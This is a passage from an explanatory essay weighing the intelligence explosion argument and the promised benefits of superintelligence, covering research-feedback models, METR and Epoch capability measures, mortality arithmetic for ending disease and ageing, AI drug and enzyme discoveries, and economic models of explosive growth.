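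All this progress took place while computing power was growing fast, which makes the estimates hard to trust. Researchers use computers to run experiments, and some of the gains that Eth and Davidson credit to the researchers may be due to the extra machines. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* could be a good deal lower. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can often stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. These points are reasonable, but they show only that an intelligence explosion might happen despite limited computing power.

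Training time is another obstacle. In the example with *r* = 1.2, the twentieth doubling takes about three days, but nobody can complete the loop that fast if a new model takes three months to train. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that progress can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time to complete each loop rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. A long training run therefore rules out infinite growth at a fixed date, but it doesn't rule out an explosion in the ordinary sense of the word.

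### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. In one model in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this requires extraordinary evidence. He recalls a famous model from 1960, when the world's population was growing extremely fast. If that growth had continued, the population would have become infinite by 2026.

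Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and later catches take longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept Moore's Law going only by putting far more people and money into it. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

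This is true, but *r* already accounts for it. An eighteenfold increase in effort is about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty-one times, at one doubling every two years. That is roughly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort, close to the values of *r* that Eth and Davidson quote for hardware, about five and seven. So research productivity can fall steeply even when *r* is well above 1. Thorstad's example shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder fast enough to stop an explosion.

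His argument about bottlenecks is more damaging. If nine tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Building a chip factory or a power station takes time, as do the experiments on people that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. A single such slow step would rule out Bostrom's 18 months. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

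Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance. This makes explosive growth less plausible, because even exponential growth in intelligence would then require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. But linear gains can eventually surpass human ability if they continue for long enough, as they did in chess, where programs went from losing to good amateurs to beating every human.

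He also has a good answer to Chalmers's example. Turing worked when computing had barely begun and the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so his success is weak evidence about returns after a hundred rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer, which suggests that design ability doesn't rise in proportion to intelligence. These objections show that I. J. Good's "unquestionably" was unjustified. Superintelligence might still arrive, because a machine can far surpass the best humans at nearly every task without being a thousand times more intelligent than they are.

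### One breakthrough or many small ones

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected machines to transform the economy, and thought it might one day double every few weeks or months instead of every fifteen years or so. But he didn't expect a single project to get far ahead of everyone else. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements by people who copy, trade with and learn from one another, so even the leading team depends on what others produce. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who built computer tools in the 1960s partly to make his own team better at building tools. The team invented the mouse but didn't come to dominate the computer industry.

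Yudkowsky replied that a few insights might matter far more than the rest. He argued that fairly small changes to a brain like a chimpanzee's had produced humans, who could go to the Moon. He also thought Engelbart's feedback loop was weak because better tools didn't change the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI system could improve its own ability to make improvements.

The NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, offers some evidence for Hanson's picture. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4% each. Two of the most active contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. AI agents had contributed little so far.

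Even so, progress through many small steps doesn't require many separate contributors. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) notes that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI research today, and that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. A company with a million competent automated researchers could find the small improvements by itself, so progress may be less widely shared than Hanson expects, even if he is right that it comes in small steps.

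### The evidence so far

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading developers believed the Singularity had arrived, in the sense that machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution. This definition is much less demanding than Good's. In a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill complain that people also use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

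METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore can't show whether progress has accelerated since then.

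The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, hasn't reached this ceiling. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. The increase is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 a year that Epoch has found since 2024. Progress on this scale has been fast, but it hasn't clearly sped up in the past year. The scale has the weakness Chalmers identified, since equal steps on it needn't be equal steps in anything else.

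These measures also can't show why progress is fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number" for AI research, which plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, for example if companies are buying enough chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

Evidence from inside the companies is more useful. 정 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* that AI wrote more than 80% of the code approved at Anthropic, Claude's developer, in May 2026, up from a single-digit percentage in January 2025. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. According to GovAI, people supervise this work only at a high level, and the share was 1% five months earlier. These figures are Anthropic's own, and it acknowledges using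 its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The share of work done by AI also doesn't show how much faster research is going. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, research would go only about a third faster.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) ask how strong feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Their basic model has two feedback loops. Past discoveries affect how easy new ones are to make, and better software produces more capable AI, which helps to improve the software. A loop's strength is the percentage change in the rate of discovery caused by a 1% improvement in the software. Progress accelerates by itself when the two strengths add up to more than 1. If the loop through past discoveries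 had a strength of 0.5 and the loop through AI had 0.4, progress would slow down. If AI became more useful to researchers and its loop rose to 0.6, progress would accelerate.

They calculate from the Epoch index that the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and Whitfill call this calibration "very loose" in their METR note and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The economists also distinguish narrow abilities, useful mainly for AI research, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An explosion in narrow abilities would produce the fantastically good programmer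 that Chalmers's argument allows for.

Twenty-two researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, express more worry in a paper published later in September. According to GovAI, preliminary evidence suggests that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, though the researchers still treat this as uncertain. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that they accept that a hardware shortage, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could stop an intelligence explosion, and that the company employees among them signed in a personal capacity. They don't really contradict the economists, who estimate how strong the feedback is now, because the 22 are asking what happens once AI does nearly all the research.

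Forecasts of when this might happen differ by decades. 정 reports that the 22 researchers think that within two years AI could mostly automate research projects that now take months. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also expects fast progress. Its forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that time horizons double every four to four and a half months. Hinton told *Fortune* (2026) that AI will close the gap with Albert Einstein, "maybe not in the next few years" but probably within about twenty.

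The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, found much longer timelines in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters. These timelines are longer partly because the Institute asked about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a company could automate AI research long before it had AI that capable.

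### How much the case for priority needs

Even the slower forecasts are enough to support premise 1. Together, the Institute's two figures suggest roughly a 40% chance of general intelligence by 2050. If general intelligence has only a one in four chance of leading to superintelligence within the following few decades, the overall chance is about 10%. An extra dollar spent on the problem is then worth a tenth of what it would be if superintelligence were certain. That is a small adjustment, since estimates of how much good the dollar does could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. To defeat the argument here, a sceptic would have to show that the chance is tiny or that superintelligence is centuries away. Thorstad's objections don't show either, and he didn't intend them to, because he was arguing against an intelligence explosion.

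The case for making this a priority doesn't depend on a sudden jump either. If Hanson is right and machines overtake people gradually, with many companies contributing, humans will still stop being the most capable minds on Earth. A gradual transition might make effort more worthwhile, because people could learn from the mistakes of weaker systems before they had to rely on stronger ones. An intelligence explosion that took a few months would leave little time for that, so most of the useful work would have to happen before it began.

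## The promise of ending disease and ageing

The case for making superintelligence a priority depends on its potential to turn out very well, and its advocates describe an end to disease and ageing in more detail than any other benefit. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it could find cures for all diseases and therapies that restore the old and the sick to youthful vigour. Doctors might regrow the neurons that a patient has lost to Alzheimer's disease, or kill every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom sees this death toll as a reason to accept some danger and not to wait too long. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of severe heart disease.

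In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more limited claim. He predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, "powerful AI" would produce the biological progress that human scientists would otherwise make over the next 50 to 100 years. He defines powerful AI, there and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology and programming, which could still leave it short of superintelligence. He expects it to defeat most diseases and thinks it might double the human lifespan, although he grants that ten years may be too short to find out whether lifespans have doubled.

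### What more intelligence can speed up

Amodei applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much, so the marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei wants people to ask in the same way how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task requires.

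Biological research takes time because cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people take years, or decades if they track long-term outcomes.

Good data are also scarce, and clever analysis can't fully make up for missing information. Amodei once collected large sets of protein measurements, but they didn't show which types of cell the proteins were in or what stage of the cell cycle those cells had reached.

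Living things are also complicated. Human metabolism connects so many reactions that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one. Some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially, so even vastly more computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.

Human constraints matter most at the later stages, when a drug has to go through clinical trials, which involve bureaucracy and ethical limits. Physical laws also limit what anyone can do, however intelligent they are.

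Amodei expects intelligence to get around most of these obstacles in time, with only the laws of physics being absolute. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. He therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

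Amodei bases his figure of 50 to 100 years on a guess about the rate of major discoveries. He thinks biology makes about one a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He guesses that powerful AI could increase the rate at least tenfold, and a tenfold increase would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments several times and can't speed up each one.

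He has three reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them. Many could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for general gene editing. Successful projects also often began as afterthoughts with little funding.

These reasons are suggestive, but each has another explanation. A scientist with one major discovery gets more money and better students, which makes a second more likely. CRISPR looks overdue only in hindsight, since bacteria have many odd features and most never became tools. The returns to drug research have also fallen steeply since the 1950s, as Thorstad pointed out, even though biologists have made many of these major discoveries since then. So a tenfold increase in discoveries might produce much less than a tenfold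 increase in cures.

### The arithmetic of mortality

Curing diseases one at a time would lengthen life much less than most people expect. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed in 1825 that adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age. In modern populations these rates double about every eight years, so a 68-year-old is about twice as likely to die in the coming year as a 60-year-old.

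Suppose medicine halved the death rate at every adult age. A 68-year-old would then face the risk that a 60-year-old faces now, a 76-year-old would face the risk of a 68-year-old, and so on. Everyone would be eight years younger as far as the risk of dying is concerned, and would live about eight years longer. In general:

years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(old death rate ÷ new death rate)

Cancer causes between a fifth and a quarter of deaths in many rich countries. If it caused that share at every age, eliminating it would add between 2.6 and 3.3 years to the average life. The gain is small because someone who avoids cancer at 75 still has a 75-year-old's risk of a heart attack, a stroke or dementia. Even preventing nine out of ten deaths at every age would add only about 27 years.

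These averages include the majority who would never have died of cancer. People who would have died of it gain about 13 years each, and a child who survives malaria may gain 60 or more. So cures are well worth having, but they can't produce the lifespans Bostrom has in mind.

Slowing ageing would extend life much more. A 30-year-old can now expect to live another 50 years. If their death rate doubled every 16 years from then on instead of every eight, they could expect another 84. Halving the speed of ageing therefore adds about 34 years, compared with eight for halving the death rate.

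Bostrom goes further and assumes that rejuvenation would stop the risk of death from rising with age. Healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose, they would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007), and half of them would still be alive after 990 years. Most deaths among people in their early twenties have external causes, such as accidents. At the same death rate, about 15,000 of the world's eight billion people would still die every day.

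Bostrom calls the figure conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and suicides. But the figure assumes that nothing else goes badly wrong for a very long time. If there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a war or other disaster that killed everyone, the average would fall to about 590 years.

He also considers a gain of only 20 years, which might be all that people would get if treatments did not affect the underlying process of ageing. By the formula above, even that would require medicine to prevent about 82% of deaths at every age. Both his main figure and Amodei's doubled lifespan therefore depend on treating ageing itself. Amodei admits that this is biologically different from curing diseases, and justifies his hope by extending the historical trend in life expectancy. The trend is weak support because much of the twentieth-century rise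 came from preventing deaths among children. Preventing each of those deaths added a whole lifetime, and rich countries have few left to prevent.

### A drug found with AI

The drug rentosertib gives some idea of which parts of medical research AI has already sped up. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Mean survival is three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a page from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the drug's trial.

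The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein, TNIK, which contributes to the scarring, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time at three to five years. After a first safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, the drug was ready for patients.

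*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a phase 2a trial, a small study mainly of safety. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned 71 adults in China to take 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks, while continuing their usual medicines. Most tolerated the drug well, although a few had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

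The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath. A change of about 80 ml is enough to matter to patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on 60 mg (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

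Each group had only about 18 people, and chance could explain the difference between them. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives the drug an advantage of 119 ml, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to nearly 250 ml. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, though patients on the highest dose reported that their coughing had improved.

A larger trial has begun but has no results yet. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says that the trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that the patients will attend 47 centres in China and that the main measure is how much lung capacity they lose in a year. The first patient took the drug in September 2026. In a statement published by Insilico Medicine (2026), the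 trial's leader, Zuojun Xu, said that approval would come three to four years after the start of this phase under favourable conditions. AI may have saved between one and a half and three and a half years at the beginning, but using it to design a drug does not shorten a 52-week trial.

Insilico Medicine also claims an effect on ageing. An ageing clock is a model that estimates a person's biological age, in this case from proteins in the blood. *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) reports that six clocks gave lower ages for treated patients, based on data from 42 people in the 12-week trial. The first author of this analysis is the company's founder and chief executive. A drug that reduces scarring and inflammation might change those proteins without slowing ageing in the rest of the body, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether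 anyone will live longer.

### The disputed enzyme

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic set up a group to see whether general AI models could speed up an earlier stage of research, the discovery of new biological mechanisms. Amodei's prediction depends on this kind of discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the group's first result on 23 September, and said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

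*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to one enzyme's gene in a virus that infects bacteria, and recognised that the row resembled CRISPR. Scientists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic believed that nobody had described the arrangement around its gene.

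Human scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs, so researchers may be able to programme the system, as they do with CRISPR. But according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, nobody yet knows what the system does, and Amodei called the finding preliminary.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Irish Times, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNA genes beside them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group hadn't published this, but Mestre had shared drafts of his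 dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude while using it for work. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre later told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, made a similar point, noting that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished material.

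Claude may have found the system entirely by itself, but people had found it first. Claude may still have been faster, since Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months to do the same search. That would fit Amodei's view that intelligence can find hidden connections in existing data. But all the experiments still required people, and Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

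### From discoveries to fewer deaths

Critics of Amodei's timetable point out that clinical trials take years. He replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to detect such a small benefit and weigh it against the side effects. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked ten times as well would need about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks it should have taken only two. If a good drug took about a year from start to finish, and companies tested many at once, his timetable would leave room for a few rounds of trial and error.

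This is a good reply for treatments that work quickly. The vaccine trials gave results within months because so many people were catching the virus. For ageing, the length of a trial depends on what the treatment does. A drug that rejuvenated people could be tested quickly. In rich countries about 3% of 75-year-olds die each year, so if 10,000 of them took a drug that halved their death rate, about 150 fewer would die in the first year. A drug that only slowed ageing would be much harder to assess. If it made death rates double every 16 years instead of every eight, the death rate among people taking it would be only about 16% lower after four years than without it. It would take centuries to confirm a lifespan of 1,400 years, although people would not need to wait for that proof before using the drug.

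Treatments also often work in animals and then fail in people. In pulmonary fibrosis, for example, researchers had proposed several targets before TNIK, and none led to an effective therapy. Amodei hopes that AI will develop animal and cell models, or even simulations, that better predict what will happen in humans. This would help most with ageing, where each round of trial and error would otherwise take decades. But researchers can only check a simulation's accuracy against results from people, so the first treatments would still depend on slow trials.

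Regulation also causes some delay. Amodei thinks much of the bureaucracy around trials is unnecessary, and notes that regulators already have a faster track for drugs with large effects. AI might also help improve the trial system or set up places with lighter rules. These changes depend on governments and the public, who may become more cautious if AI produces far more drugs than regulators can check, or if an early one does serious harm.

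After approval, a treatment still has to reach people. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record here, because doctors generally use new drugs once they exist. That is true in rich countries, but the 170,000 daily deaths happen all over the world. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the world was not free of the disease until 1980. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics cure most cases. Amodei acknowledges that getting new treatments to everyone will be a challenge. The case for material abundance includes the question of how much greater wealth would help.

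Bostrom makes the strongest promise about health, but he concedes that systems just short of human-level general AI are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because many medical innovations need extensive trials and then more time to reach enough people to affect global death rates. If death rates do change suddenly around that point, he says, they are more likely to rise than fall, because such systems could also help people make biological weapons or start wars.

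The same delays would affect a superintelligence, at least at first. Bostrom's basic model assumes that death rates drop as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully. If the treatments took ten years to develop, test and distribute, about 620 million people would die during that time at today's rate. A superintelligence might shorten the delay considerably, for example by getting a treatment right the first time, but it would still need to manufacture the treatment and persuade people to take it.

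### What requires superintelligence

Some of this progress doesn't require superintelligence. AlphaFold, which won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the structures of proteins and does little else. Specialised programs found rentosertib's target and designed the molecule. Claude is a general system, but biologists gave its agents instructions for the enzyme search and did the laboratory work.

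Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that humanity should pursue cures without building a smarter-than-human mind. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines already hold great promise, and narrow AI can speed up the work. For people who will die before the cures arrive, they recommend preserving their brains until medicine can revive them. They are much too confident that this would work. Nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, and it is unknown whether preservation keeps enough of a person's memory and character.

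The mortality arithmetic limits what narrow tools can achieve by attacking one disease after another, but they might also help with ageing. Bostrom accepts that an effective therapy for ageing could come from less advanced AI, or from medical research without AI, though he finds this more plausible if general AI is still several decades away. Defeating ageing may therefore not require a superintelligence, but a superintelligence might do it sooner, and could perhaps carry out repairs as difficult as regrowing a damaged brain.

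Amodei's version of the promise depends on AI that falls awkwardly between narrow tools and superintelligence. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay slightly above the level of the smartest humans for five to ten years, and gives no reason why it should stop there. Amodei does expect powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because experiments and other physical limits will slow down even a much more intelligent system. If he is right, superintelligence would add relatively little to what his Nobel-level systems could do in medicine, at least in the first decade. Cures might come sooner than he predicts if the commenter is right, but people would have to make a superintelligence safe before they could rely on it for any of them.

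Some people would benefit more than others from the extra speed. A healthy 30-year-old who expects to live another 50 years could still benefit from a treatment for ageing that took 40 years to arrive. Someone diagnosed today with pulmonary fibrosis can expect to live three or four years, about as long as rentosertib will take to reach approval if everything goes well.

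## The promise of ending scarcity

In the passage of "Why Work Toward the Singularity?" that the Technology Liberation Front reprinted, Yudkowsky suggests that advanced nanotechnology might make energy and matter so plentiful that someone could produce a million tons of bananas on a whim. He then asks, "So what?", and replies that smarter people might be able to answer that question.

Economists call something scarce if there is less of it than people would want at a price of zero. Food is scarce even in rich countries, because growing it takes land and labour that could be used for something else. A promise to end scarcity can mean that nobody will be poor, that nobody will have to work, or that everyone can have every material thing they want.

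Ending poverty is the least demanding part of ending scarcity. The world already produces goods and services worth more than $13,000 per person each year, many times what it takes to lift someone out of extreme poverty, yet hundreds of millions of people remain extremely poor. Ending the need to work requires machines that can do the work and a way to share what they produce with people who have no wages.

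The idea of ending every material limit may not make sense. Singularity Utopia (2011) argues in *Post Scarcity Awareness As An Antidote To Despair* that if computers grew on trees and the world were one forest, nobody could sell a computer, and that after scarcity everything will be free in the same way. But in that world, land without computer trees would be scarce and therefore very expensive.

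### Growth without a shortage of workers

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could raise the growth of world output to 30% a year, which it calls explosive. Output would then double in under three years and grow more than a hundredfold in 18 years.

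The argument starts from the fact that an economy can turn this year's output into more machines but not into more workers. If a bakery with ten bakers and ten ovens buys ten more ovens but can't find any more bakers, most of the new ovens stand idle. If a machine could do a baker's job, the owner could buy ten machine bakers along with the ten ovens, double the output, and spend some of the extra income on more of both.

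Erdil and Besiroglu put numbers on this. They take a common estimate of how much computing a human brain does, and work out that an AI system equivalent to one worker would have cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity at 2023 prices. In their simplest model, with no improvement in technology at all, growth passes 30% a year if this cost is below a limit that depends on *s*, the share of output that people save and invest:

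cost of one AI worker < $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

If people save a fifth of output, as Western countries often have, the limit is about $15,000 per AI worker, so the economy only just qualifies. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, each AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu expected falling chip prices to help, but demand can raise prices. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier.

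More AI workers would also mean more researchers and better technology, so output could accelerate in the way Eth and Davidson describe for software. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this happens if a 1% increase in every input that investment can expand raises output by more than 0.68%. They base this threshold on estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find in the American economy. Output would rise by 1% if investment could expand every input. Limits on land and energy could make the increase smaller, but much of both is still unused. Buildings and roads cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use.

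Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the possibility that governments could hold growth back by restricting AI, but they doubt that restrictions would work for several decades, because any country could gain so much by abandoning them. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out both, and Parliament had given up by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can replace nearly all labour arrives, though they acknowledge that such economies would be unlike any that economists have studied.

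### The tasks that are left

The main objection is that the slowest tasks limit the rest of the economy, which is a broader version of Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Tasks are complements if it is below 1, and strong complements if it is 0.5.

With an elasticity of 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If a driver going 60 km/h could cover half the distance in no time, her average speed would double to 120 km/h. If she could cover nine tenths of it in no time, her average would rise tenfold to 600 km/h. Similarly, output at most doubles if half the tasks in an economy become free, and rises at most tenfold if 90% do.

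These limits assume that the people who used to do the free tasks now do nothing useful. If half the tasks become free and everyone moves to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and output rises fourfold. If 90% become free and everyone moves, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, and output rises a hundredfold. If *f* is the share of tasks that still need people and σ is the elasticity, the most that output can be multiplied by is:

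(1 ÷ *f*)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) if nobody moves

(1 ÷ *f*)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)) if everybody moves

A real economy would end up somewhere in between, because workers can't move quickly between occupations as different as accounting and surgery. The speed of the change matters too. A tenfold rise in output requires growth of about 26% a year if it takes ten years, but less than 5% a year if it takes fifty.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones is more pessimistic than this model. He calculates that making all software free would raise American output by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. In another of his illustrative calculations, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. The formula above gives a gain that small if the elasticity is about 0.2 and no displaced workers move to other work.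 If they all moved, output would at least double, however low the elasticity. The 19% figure therefore depends on millions of skilled people finding no other useful work, which seems unlikely to last more than a few years.

Economists also disagree about which tasks will be automated last. Moravec's paradox is that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking or folding a shirt. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would keep some work even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate, but it assumes that such a task exists. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that the bottleneck is checking what AI systems have done. A law firm that can produce a thousand contracts an hour still needs somebody to read them before a client signs. Abundance therefore depends partly on alignment,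 because the less people can trust AI systems, the more of the economy has to wait for a human to check their work.

Bottlenecks delay the gains from automation but can also make them arrive suddenly. On a journey at 60 km/h, making 10% of the distance instant raises the average speed by about 7 km/h, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by 600 km/h. Similarly, an economy could automate tasks at a steady pace for decades without much extra growth, and then grow explosively as the last few tasks are automated.

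Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to American history. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened. They relied on ChatGPT to research which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date only marks when the model's last bottleneck disappears.

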